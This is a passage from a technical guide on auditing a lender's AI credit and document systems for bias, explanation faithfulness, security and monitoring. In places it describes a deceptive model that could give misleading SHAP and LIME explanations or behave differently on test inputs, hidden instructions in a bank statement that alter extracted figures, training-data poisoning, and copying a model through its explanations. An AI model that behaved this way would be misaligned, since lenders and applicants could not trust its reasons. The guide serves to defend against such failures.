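Another model, from Mistral, refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so a test of its decisions alone would have found little wrong, but the reasons it gave were very different. For applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused both times, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the white neighbourhoods. Applicants given only this reason cannot tell whether to dispute a wrong income figure or save for a larger deposit.

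Larger models might do better. Agarwal and colleagues also note that missing information, such as credit scores, may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood, and the prompt stated each neighbourhood's minority share outright. The lender should still test the assistant's reasons separately from its decisions.

### Whether people notice wrong answers

An attacker who controls only the explanation can try to make a wrong answer convincing. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how well this works on 205 people recruited through a US university and Amazon's online labour marketplace. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether their rating came mainly from the explanation, their own knowledge or their attitude to AI.

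A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers varied them along four dimensions:

- the reasoning, such as an analogy, a list of steps or a hypothetical alternative
- the evidence, such as citations and statistics, or an equation
- the tone, which could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- the presentation, either plain text or text with visual emphasis.

They removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, as a careful attacker would. The table shows average trust scores. The figures for all ratings combine the study's results by subject.

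| Ratings included | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.43 | 4.81 |
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the second row, which covers about 65% of the ratings and shows nearly identical trust in wrong and correct answers. Participants who spotted an error because they knew the subject would often have attributed their rating to their own knowledge, which puts those ratings in the third row. The second row therefore leaves out many of the people best able to catch mistakes. Across all ratings, participants trusted correct answers more than wrong ones, by a little under 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

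On hard questions and business questions, participants trusted wrong answers more than correct ones. These results are more worrying for a lender, because loan officers consult a model mainly about cases they find hard to judge. Explanations with citations or statistics and a neutral tone tended to be the most persuasive, while flattery generally did worse. The study's ranking of exact combinations is less reliable, because each of the 126 combinations received only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average, and some may have ranked high by luck.

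Younger and less educated participants showed the smallest difference in trust between correct and wrong answers. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 1.07 points among people aged 65 or over, but only five participants were that old. It was 0.19 points for people with some college education or an associate degree and 0.59 for those with a master's degree. Age and education probably overlap in this sample, since many young participants may have been students, and the study did not separate the two effects.

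Fan and colleagues also count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable. These participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.61 on average, higher than less trusting groups did. But they rated their trust in correct answers at 5.78, so they distinguished right from wrong better than the other groups. They were therefore the most vulnerable if vulnerability means trusting wrong answers, but not if it means failing to tell wrong answers from correct ones.

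### What trust ratings leave out

The participants rated their trust but made no decisions. A loan officer who rates a recommendation 5 out of 7 may still check the payslip, while one who rates it 3 may accept it because 40 more files are waiting. A mean of 4.5 could also come from a group in which everyone is mildly unsure, or from one in which half the people are not convinced and the other half are, and would probably act on the wrong answer.

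Every answer in the study came with an explanation, so the results do not show how much people would have trusted the same answers without one. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than in a working system, and average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 as people worked through the questions. The participants were not professionals and faced no consequences for misplaced trust. To learn whether explanations help its officers, the lender has to count the correct and incorrect recommendations they accept.

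### A sequence of checks for the lender

The lender can begin by running SHAP and LIME several times each on the same 200 refused applicants, to learn how much each method's results vary by chance. It should then compare the rankings of inputs rather than the values, because the two methods often express their results in different units. Suppose the top factor changes between runs in 4% of cases for SHAP and 10% for LIME, but differs between the two methods in 35%. Chance is unlikely to explain that much disagreement, so staff should examine those cases. Staff can conclude less from agreement, because both methods rely on unrealistic copies and the same deceptive model can produce misleading explanations from both.

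The next check is to change the named factor and rescore the application. In the lender's simplified formula, low income accounted for −1.0 of one applicant's score, so raising that applicant's income to the average should add 1.0. If the score from the working model rises by only 0.2, the attribution was probably wrong or income matters only in combination with something else. Either way, a letter that gives low income as the main reason would mislead the applicant. Staff should also change factors missing from the explanation, because testing only the named ones cannot show whether it is incomplete.

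The altered applications need to look real and reach the model through the normal application system, or a deceptive model might treat them differently. Pairs of real past applicants who differ in little except the factor being tested are better, though a lender may not have many. For the document assistant, staff should first check that the cited fact appears in the document, a step that would have exposed the invented credit problems in Agarwal and colleagues' study. They can then delete the cited passage and run the statement again several times.

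To test stability, staff make near-identical copies of an application, for example by changing income by 1% or 2%, and keep the copies whose score hardly changes. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) proposed a stability score that gives more weight to changes in the most important inputs. The weights are proportional to 1 for the top-ranked input, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, so with two inputs they are two-thirds and one-third.

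Suppose a more complicated model gives the same attributions as before, −1.0 for income and −0.3 for area, but a near-identical copy gives −0.8 and −0.6. The weighted change is (2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.3), or 0.23. The weighted size of the original explanation is (2/3 × 1.0) + (1/3 × 0.3), or 0.77. The stability score is 1 − 0.23/0.77, or about 0.70, where 1 means no change. Staff would average the change over many copies. Văduva and colleagues tried the score on data about credit risk, customer losses and staff turnover, and found that stability depended on the type of model. A low score may mean that the model itself behaves erratically. Even a high score does not establish faithfulness, because software that always attributed the decision to low income would score 1.

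The lender should then look for proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic. It can average each input's attribution by group. If area contributes −0.25 on average in group B and +0.06 in group A, area puts the average group B applicant 0.31 points behind the average group A applicant. Staff can also train a small model to guess an applicant's group from the credit model's inputs. Always guessing A would be right for the 80% of applicants in group A, so the small model must be right more than 80% of the time to show that the inputs reveal group membership.

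Neither test is enough if the supplier may have tampered with the explanations. Staff should also rescore the same application with a different neighbourhood, as Agarwal and colleagues did. In their most extreme result, one model's refusal rate for applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York fell from 54.7% to 34.0% when they substituted a matched white neighbourhood in the same applications.

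Finally, the lender should test its loan officers with seeded errors. Staff prepare 60 past cases in which they know the right decision, and attach a wrong recommendation with a persuasive explanation to 20 of them. Half the officers see the explanations and half see only the recommendations. The average results might look like this:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
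| Right recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 38 | 34 |
| Correct decisions, out of 60 | 46 | 46 |

The totals are equal, but the explanations have made officers more willing to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. Whether that helps depends on how often the model is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, these officers would make about 78 mistakes with explanations and 163 without. If an attack made 500 of them wrong, the officers would make 325 mistakes with explanations and 275 without. Explanations that improve decisions in an ordinary month could make an attack more damaging. The lender should report the two acceptance rates separately, and include few enough errors that officers do not become unusually suspicious.

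### Using a simple model instead

The lender could avoid many of these checks by using a credit model simple enough to read, such as a weighted sum of a dozen inputs or a short series of yes-or-no questions. Staff could then calculate each input's contribution directly instead of estimating it from unrealistic copies. A supplier would also find it much harder to hide a penalty for group membership in a formula the lender can inspect, provided the lender confirms that this formula is the one in use.

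Simple models can be nearly as accurate as complicated ones, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. On Niewzwaag and colleagues' unaltered loan data, logistic regression was about 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the transformer, or about 10 more wrong decisions in 10,000. The gap will vary with the data and may be larger where inputs interact in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent.

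A readable model can still be unfair or insecure. Anyone can see the weight on area in the lender's formula, but the formula doesn't show how far that weight acts as a penalty for belonging to group B. If one input is a risk score from the credit bureau, the formula is only as clear as the bureau's own model. Simple models are also not always harder to attack. In Chan and Tong's experiments, the older poisoning method did far more harm to logistic regression than to nearest neighbours. A short formula is also easier for a dishonest broker to work out.

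The lender should build a simple credit model first and adopt a more complicated one only if it performs clearly better for both groups on verified test records. The gain should be large enough to justify the extra testing and the risk of giving applicants false reasons.

The document assistant still needs a language model because a weighted sum cannot extract information from a bank statement. The lender can limit the language model to extracting specific figures, such as monthly income and the number of missed payments, and pass those to the simple credit model. A hidden instruction in the statement could still change a figure, but an officer can check a figure against the statement in a few seconds. This is much easier than judging whether a fluent paragraph gives the real reasons for a summary.

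## Choosing safeguards without making another failure worse

A credit model simple enough for staff to read is also easier for an outsider to copy. Most safeguards involve a similar trade-off. A filter that blocks hostile messages also blocks some honest ones, and training that makes a model harder to fool may protect one group more than another. A lender should therefore measure how much each safeguard reduces the attack and how it affects accuracy and the gap between groups.

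### Detailed explanations

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies in which researchers used explanations to copy a model, find out whose records trained it, or reconstruct someone's private details.

A broker who sees attributions could work out the weights in the lender's simplified score, 0.5 × income + 0.3 × area, from just two applications. Each attribution is a weight multiplied by a distance from the average, so if the applications' incomes differ by 2 units, their income attributions differ by 1.0, and the broker can calculate that the weight is 0.5. If the applications also differ in area, the broker can find that weight from the same pair. Two applications that differ in every field would be enough to find the weights in a linear formula of any length. A broker who saw only "approved" or "declined" would need many more applications.

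Complicated models take longer to copy, but explanations still help an attacker copy them. In one experiment in the review, a copy of a digit-recognition model reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries when each reply showed how sensitive the output was to every pixel, compared with 1,000 queries when each reply was only a label. Another group of researchers used replies that described a small change that would reverse the decision, as a lender might write "we would have approved you with $3,000 more income". After 1,000 queries, their copy of an income-prediction model agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

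Explanations can also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. With a lender's model, this can expose the private fact that the person once had a loan. One attack measures how much an applicant's details would have to change to reverse the decision, since a model may treat the records it trained on differently from new ones. On home-loan data, it identified 5.13% of the people in the training set while wrongly naming 1% of those outside it. On census and diabetes data, several versions of the attack did little better than guessing.

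An applicant's own letter can also reveal their income. Anyone who knows that the weight on income is 0.5, and sees an income attribution of −1.0, can work out that the applicant earns 2 units less than average. Oksuz and colleagues report that exact SHAP values allow perfect reconstruction of the inputs when the model is linear, and that researchers recovered approximate inputs from Google, Microsoft and IBM services. This can happen even if the applicant is not in the training data, so protecting that data does not prevent it.

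Switching explanations off closes only one of the five routes in the review. An attacker can also derive explanations from the model's predictions, obtain a report meant for someone else, misuse privileged access to the model, or study a simplified version the company has published. For instance, a broker using the lender's online quote tool can request an exact score, raise the income by one unit and request another. The score rises by 0.5, the weight the missing explanation would have shown.

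The lender has four main options:

| Option | What it protects | What stays exposed | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attributions for applicants | Nothing | The formula, and the applicant's details if the letter leaks | Little, for honest applicants |
| Ranked reasons without figures | Exact weights and most personal details | The order of the reasons, which a patient attacker can still use | Applicants cannot see how much each reason counted |
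| Query limits | The model, against repeated probing from one account | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts; leaked letters | Brokers with many honest clients run out of queries |
| Full attributions for authorised staff only | The model and applicants, against outsiders who rely on released explanations | Staff accounts, stored reports, and anything an attacker can derive from scores | Applicants cannot check the reasoning, and the law may entitle them to reasons |

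Oksuz and colleagues do not rank these options and found no defence that works against every attack. Results for adding noise to explanations vary widely. In one study, a mix of noise, masking and clipping cut leakage about training records by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. In another, altering the explanations changed the success of a copying attack by less than 0.7 percentage points.

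This lender would probably do best to give applicants ranked reasons in their letters, show full attributions to authorised staff, and log who opens them. Applicants would lose little reliable information, since Patel found SHAP's rankings much steadier than its values. The quote tool should return a price band instead of a score, or it will undo the benefit of withholding full attributions from applicants.

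To measure how well each option protects the model, a tester can try to copy the model under each one and count how often the copy agrees with the original on new applications. The tester should keep the number of queries and the rest of the attack the same, and run one version using only the decisions. Otherwise, a better attack could make an explanation look more dangerous than it is. To measure how much each option damages the explanations, staff can put a wrong income figure in some test files and see whether people reading the letters notice it.

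### Training against hostile inputs

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for small changes to inputs that make the model err, and trains the model to give the right answer despite them. This makes the model harder to fool, but groups may not benefit equally because some have more members close to the decision boundary.

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "robustness bias" for cases where a model's decisions are easier to change for one group than for another. In its simplest example, a model classifies every case correctly, yet an alteration of a given size can change the result for 70% of one group and 30% of another. Ordinary accuracy and fairness figures would show no difference between the groups. The paper also reports less robust subgroups in real image models, some of them defined by race or gender. This matters to lenders even without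 an attacker, because a small error in a credit bureau file can also push a good borrower below the cut-off.

They measure the bias by counting how many correct decisions in each group stay correct when the inputs change by a given amount, then repeating the count for other amounts. The lender can do the same with plausible changes to income or debt.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that adversarial training can create a gap in accuracy between categories, in this case categories of image rather than groups of people. With ordinary training, the model misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. Adversarial training raised those errors to 34.8% and 6.1%. Under attack, the original model got everything wrong, while the retrained one got 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars wrong. Accuracy fell more for cats when there was no attack and improved less under attack,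 although the dataset had equal numbers of cats and cars.

One proof covers two categories, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. Adversarial training treats every example as if an attacker had moved it towards the other category. The boundary that works best for these shifted examples lies closer to the spread-out category, so the model misclassifies more of that category's unaltered members. A small group of borrowers with unusually varied finances could be misclassified more often for the same reason, though the proof does not cover that case.

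*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, November 2026) compared men with women using 45,222 records from the Adult income dataset, with sex left out of the model's inputs. The attack could change six numeric fields, including age, working hours and capital gains, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression and a small neural network in three ways, and repeated everything on three random splits of the data.

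The fairness limit capped the square of the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on attacked training records. A cap of 0.015 therefore allows a gap of √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. The limit does not directly control the final yes-or-no predictions, so the researchers measured those separately. The table shows the average results with the 0.015 cap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The last two columns give men's rate minus women's, in percentage points.

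| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, strongest attack | Gap in favourable predictions, strongest attack | Gap in true positive rates, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial, with limit | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
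| Neural network | Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Neural network | Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Neural network | Adversarial, with limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Adversarial training worked as a security measure and prevented most of the attack's effect on the gap in favourable predictions. It barely reduced the gap that existed without an attack, which fell only from 19.0 to 18.5 points for logistic regression and from 18.6 to 18.3 for the neural network. Adding the fairness limit roughly halved that gap but lowered balanced accuracy under attack by 3 to 5 points.

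The limit also changed which sex had the higher true positive rate. With logistic regression and no attack, adversarial training left men's rate 17.3 points above women's. The limit lowered men's rate by about 15.8 points and raised women's by 4.5, which put women 3 points ahead. Most of the change came from treating men worse. Their rate of favourable predictions fell by 8.4 points, while women's rose by less than 1. A lender that closed its approval gap this way would turn down many more good borrowers in group A and help few people in group B.

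Results near zero are uncertain because the gap in true positive rates varied by about 5 points between runs. The strictest limit had a much clearer effect on logistic regression under the strongest attack. It reduced the gap in favourable predictions to 0.25 points but left women's true positive rate 19.9 points above men's. Balanced accuracy fell to 59.0%, lower than with ordinary training, so the limit more than cancelled the security benefit.

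Rivas and Frank did not test the fairness limit without adversarial training, so their results don't show how much of the reversal each caused. They also used a single old dataset, and their assumption that an attacker can alter age is not very realistic.

### Privacy noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. If two training sets differ in one record, the probability of any given result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, plus a small allowance, δ. A lower ε means stronger privacy. The usual method limits how much each record can change the model at each training step, then adds random noise.

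Capping each record's influence on the model can reduce a small group's influence more than a large group's. Suppose one training step uses 90 records from group A, each with an influence of 1, and 10 from group B, each with an influence of 4 because the model fits them poorly. Without a cap, B contributes 40 of the 130 units of influence, or 31%. With a cap of 1, it contributes 10 of 100. The noise added for privacy is then more likely to obscure B's remaining influence. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes unequal results to this capping, to unequal numbers of records and to differences in the strength of the patterns the model has to learn.

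Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested the method on six datasets, five of them about people. Overall accuracy fell on all six. The accuracy gap between groups widened significantly on three of the five: Adult, COMPAS and a set of celebrity photographs. On an employment dataset that compared people with and without difficulty seeing, the statistical parity and equalised odds differences widened significantly but the accuracy gap did not, so a lender that checked only the accuracy gap would miss a change like this.

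Earlier research suggested that adjusting the training settings for private models would remove the problem. When Demelius and colleagues tried this, the extra accuracy gap disappeared on COMPAS and shrank on Adult, but did not shrink on the photographs. Testing different settings also weakens the privacy protection somewhat. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, stopping the cap from falling too low, and reports better accuracy for the worst-served category.

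Small groups may have more to lose from weak privacy, so leaving the noise out is not clearly fairer. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) trained a model on coloured digits without the paper's defence and tested how much the model revealed about one planted record. The measured leakage, on the same scale as ε, was 1.145 for a record from a minority subgroup and 0.043 for one from the majority. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) concludes that the effect of privacy on fairness depends on the data.

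Replacing real records with synthetic ones does not avoid the problem either. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling each group separately under strong privacy protection disadvantaged the minority when the groups differed in size. The lender should try to identify training records from each group with and without the noise, then compare the drop in successful identifications with the change in that group's error rates.

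### Removing unusual training records

A poisoning defence that deletes unusual training records can also delete genuine ones from small groups. *Like Oil and Water* measured this effect on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were the smallest group. The defence cut the attack's success rate to 0.1%, but accuracy for the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped the defence from deleting under-represented images. Overall accuracy was 94.0% with those deletions and 93.9% without them, so checking only overall accuracy and the attack's success rate would have missed the harm to the worst-served group.

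Conversely, a fairness safeguard can make a model easier to attack. Some training methods give extra weight to records that a model finds hard to learn, on the theory that many of these come from small groups. On the same kind of photographs, one such method also gave extra weight to the poisoned images. The attack then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept those images from getting the extra weight.

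The lender can avoid much of this by having its software flag unusual records for staff review instead of deleting them. Suppose it flags 2% of group A's loans and 8% of group B's. Staff check 100 flagged loans from each group against the payment ledger and find that 97 of B's are genuine. The software is mostly flagging customers of a kind that is rare in its data, and deleting their records would make the next model worse for them.

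Those checks also produce verified examples of both genuine and false records. *SAGE* (2026) proposes using both kinds to clean the rest of the data, because some existing defences discard large amounts of good data to remove poisoned records. The genuine examples need to include plenty from group B, or the new filter will have the same weakness. The lender should track the share of planted false records the filter catches and the share of genuine records it removes in each group, then run the poisoning tests described earlier on the retrained model.

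### Input filters

Suppose the lender adds a customer chat assistant and a filter that blocks abusive or hostile messages. In one month, 10,000 customers each send one legitimate message. Most write in the main language, but 1,000 use a less common one.

| | Legitimate messages | Wrongly blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Less common language | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
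| All customers | 10,000 | 130 | 1.3% |

The overall rate of 1.3% doesn't show that the filter wrongly blocks messages in the other language four times as often as those in the main language. The overall rate can fall even as this gap widens. If an update halves the main-language rate to 0.5%, the filter wrongly blocks 85 messages and the overall rate drops to 0.85%, but customers who write in the other language become eight times as likely as main-language customers to have a message wrongly blocked.

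In recent measurements, the size and direction of such gaps depended heavily on the filter. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studied guards, which are models that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. They translated the user's request into five languages and changed nothing else, including the action. The share of harmless actions blocked by one open model, Nemotron 3.5 30B, rose by 4.7 percentage points in German and 5.0 in Amharic but hardly changed in French. The share blocked by Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change at all. ShieldAgent, a guard built for this job, blocked fewer harmless actions in every translation. Some individual cases were much more extreme than the averages. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of steps that another guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

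Language bias can also put English prompts at a disadvantage. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

Models can judge text differently depending on its dialect, even within a single language. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated text in African American English as more toxic than text in standard American English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that one emotion classifier's false positive rate was 25% on text with few features of the dialect and 60% on text with many. A customer could trip an "angry message" filter by writing in their usual dialect. Training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the filters developers use to clean it disproportionately remove African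 American English.

A low false-block rate can mean that a filter is poor at recognising abuse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. The larger of two Qwen3Guard filters flagged 26.2% of harmless messages in English and 19.9% in Hindi written in Latin script, but it missed 8.6% of veiled hate speech in English and 77.1% in Hindi. The harmless messages deliberately resembled hate speech, and the filter was designed to screen requests to chatbots, so false-block rates in everyday use should be much lower. The comparison still shows why the lender has to report missed attacks alongside false blocks for each language. Making the filter less sensitive for one language would reduce its false blocks but also let more abuse through to the people who speak it.

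Some apparent gaps between groups come from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers used identical sentences and changed only the group, the excess shrank to 3.6 points (range 0.2 to 7.8). Much of the original gap came from slurs that members of a group use among themselves, which the test included only for some groups. People who write that way still have their messages blocked, so the lender should report results for both matched sentences and real messages.

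Chance alone can also make one language appear worse served than the others. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, the best and worst results will differ by an average of 9.2 points when tested on 100 messages per language, and 4.6 points with 400. To detect one language that does 10 points worse than the rest, they recommend about 200 messages per language, or about 800 for a 5-point difference. The lender's simpler comparison needs roughly 420 legitimate messages from each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 4%.

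### The release table

Before releasing a safeguard, the lender should run the same tests with and without it and compare the results. The figures below are invented. In this example, the lender still holds back any change that worsens a group difference by more than 3 points. The last results column shows group B's rate minus group A's, except for the filter, where it shows the rate for the less common language minus the rate for the main one.

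| Safeguard | Security, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Group difference, before → after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked reasons instead of full attributions | Decisions a copied model gets right after 100 queries: 98% → 81% | 85.0% → 85.0% | Letters with a wrong main reason: 1 → 1 point | Release |
| Adversarial training | Altered bad applications approved: 30% → 12% | 85.0% → 84.2% | Good borrowers refused after a small data error: 1 → 3 points | Release |
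| Privacy noise | Training records identified, at a 1% false-alarm rate: 5% → 1.5% | 85.0% → 83.6% | Wrong decisions: 0 → 4 points | Hold and adjust |
| Automatic deletion of unusual records | Planted false records removed: 0% → 90% | 85.0% → 84.9% | Good borrowers refused: 2 → 6 points | Hold; have staff check flagged records |
| Chat filter | Hostile messages stopped: 0% → 92% | Legitimate messages delivered: 100% → 98.7% | Legitimate messages blocked: 0 → 3 points | Passes the rule, but see below |

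The chat filter meets a 3-percentage-point limit even though it wrongly blocks one group of customers four times as often as the other. Such a limit is too lenient for rare errors, so the lender should also limit the ratio, for instance by requiring that no group's false-block rate be more than twice another's. Under that rule, the lender would either hold the filter back or have a person review blocked messages in the less common language quickly enough that customers barely notice.

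The lender also needs a row for all the safeguards it plans to use together. Adversarial training and privacy noise can both make a model less accurate for a small group, and two changes that each widen a gap by 2 points could together widen it by 4. If the combination fails, the lender should first reconsider the safeguard that harms group B most relative to the security it provides.

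## Monitoring bias, explanations, reliability and security together

Tests before release show how a system behaved when tested. Afterwards, the applicants may change, staff may retrain the model, or an attacker may alter something the tests did not cover. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later, after retraining or a shift in the regional mix of applicants, its accuracy is unchanged. The gap between groups has grown past the limit that would have stopped its release, but nobody receives an alert because nobody is measuring the gap.

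Real companies seem to have the same gap. A review of the field, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), lists inadequate coverage of fairness, ethics and safety among the known problems. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 people who work on such systems. Respondents reported declining performance, slow responses and security violations in live systems, and asked for better ways to monitor fairness.

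### Six categories, and where bias falls among them

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out why monitoring is hard. NIST published their report in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two small workshops brought together 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and a larger one had 157 attendees. (That makes 216, although the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) Rao and colleagues concentrated on systems that generate text and images, but they consider the ideas relevant to other kinds of AI. They sorted what they collected into six categories of monitoring:

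| Category | Question | What the lender might watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Accuracy, calibration, drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times, failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How officers use attributions |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Logins, edits to the loan table |
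| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether refusal letters give reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote "human flourishing"? | Who gets credit and who does not |

Some obstacles affected every category. Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, could not see inside models or suppliers' systems, and struggled to keep up with new releases. Competitive pressure discouraged them from spending time on oversight, and qualified staff were expensive and hard to find. Others were more specific, such as logs scattered across many machines and correct answers that arrived late or never. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report leaves open how often monitoring should happen and who should do it.

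The codebook in Appendix C of the report defines each category and gives sample quotations. It does not mention bias or explainability, and it places transparency under human factors. Elsewhere, the report lists explainability among the visibility problems that affect all six categories, and it places a question about whether some groups suffer more harm than others under large-scale impacts.

These categories are a reasonable way to sort workshop remarks, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they overlap. They would be a poor way to divide monitoring among teams. The gap between groups A and B could count as a functionality problem because the model judges B's applicants less well, a compliance problem because discrimination may be unlawful, or a large-scale impact. If each category had its own team, all three teams could assume that another was monitoring the gap.

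Separate teams also miss connections between events. Suppose that shortly before the lender's last retraining, its security staff saw someone log in to the loan table at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar laptop. The password was correct, so they closed the alert. The data team received a file of purchased loans from a new seller and found its format correct. After the retraining, loan officers noticed that refusal letters mentioned neighbourhood more often, which seemed plausible. A month later, the fairness reviewers saw that the gap had doubled and wondered whether the local economy was the cause. Each team responded sensibly to what it knew, but nobody knew enough to ask whether the login, the new file and the wider gap were connected.

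### One record for each decision

The lender's teams can stay separate if they all work from the same records. Each decision by the credit model should produce one record with eight fields. For each field, the table gives an example from one refused application, the signals that staff can compute from the field, how often they should compute them, and who is responsible.

| Field, with an example | Signals | How often | Owner |
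|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data version: version 14, trained on the loan table of 24 September | Any new version; settings that differ from the approved ones | At every change | Model team |
| Input source: broker 27; credit bureau file of 3 October | New sources; each source's share of applications; values outside the usual range | On arrival | Data team |
| Output: declined after 1.2 seconds | Approval rates and gaps, by group and loan product; slow or missing answers | Rates weekly and monthly; delays hourly | Fairness reviewers; IT operations for delays |
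| Confidence: 64% chance of repayment | Average confidence by group; share of cases close to the cut-off | Weekly | Credit-risk team |
| Explanation: area first, income second | Commonest reasons for refusal in each group; disagreement between SHAP and LIME on a sample | Monthly | Model team |
| Human override: none | Overrides by officer and by group | Monthly | Head of lending |
| Access event: night-time login to the loan table, 22 September | Unusual logins, new permissions, unexplained edits | Immediately | Security team |
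| Later outcome: not yet known | Missed first payments, calibration, equalised odds | Monthly, as results arrive | Credit-risk team |

An access event, such as a login to the loan table, does not belong to any one application, so the record can link to a list of the people and programs that changed the model, its settings or its training data before that version went live. If the lender later distrusts a login, it can find every decision that login may have affected.

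The override field should be stored alongside the model's original output, without replacing it. Suppose the retrained model refuses 120 more people in group B and officers overturn 80 of those refusals. Final approvals in B are then 1,040, or 52%, and the approval gap between the groups is 8 points. That is close enough to the usual 6 points to be mistaken for chance variation, but the gap in the model's original decisions is 12 points.

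Few existing logs contain all this. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to responsible-AI libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. The projects' logs did not record fairness measures or SHAP values. Public code may differ from what banks run internally, but a lender should check its own logs before assuming they contain the explanation its officers saw.

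Security standards cover part of the record. In December 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, published an AI security standard that requires operators to log system and user actions. It recommends that they analyse these logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour, including the effects of drift or poisoning, and that they also log changes to a model's standing instructions and other settings. Such changes are worth logging because even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour and introduce bias or drift, according to NIST's draft outline of security controls for predictive AI (2026). ETSI's monitoring provisions do not mention gaps between groups, so a lender could follow them without ever calculating one.

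Two standards on AI logging may lead to a common format. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users. The lender needs to log both kinds, since retraining the model and the closure of a car dealer can change the gap by the same amount.

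### Whether the gap has really widened

Approval rates vary from month to month because different people apply, even when nothing else has changed. For an approval rate *p* among *n* applicants, the standard error is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). To find the standard error of a difference between independent rates, staff square each rate's standard error, add the squares and take the square root.

The lender's total approvals fell from 5,880 to 5,760, or from 58.8% to 57.6%. The standard error of that change is √(0.588 × 0.412 ÷ 10,000 + 0.576 × 0.424 ÷ 10,000), or 0.70 percentage points, so the 1.2-point fall is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone produces a change at least that large, up or down, about one month in twelve, so a manager watching total approvals would have little reason to act.

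The change in the gap involves four rates, two for each group:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 8,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 2,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 8,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0176

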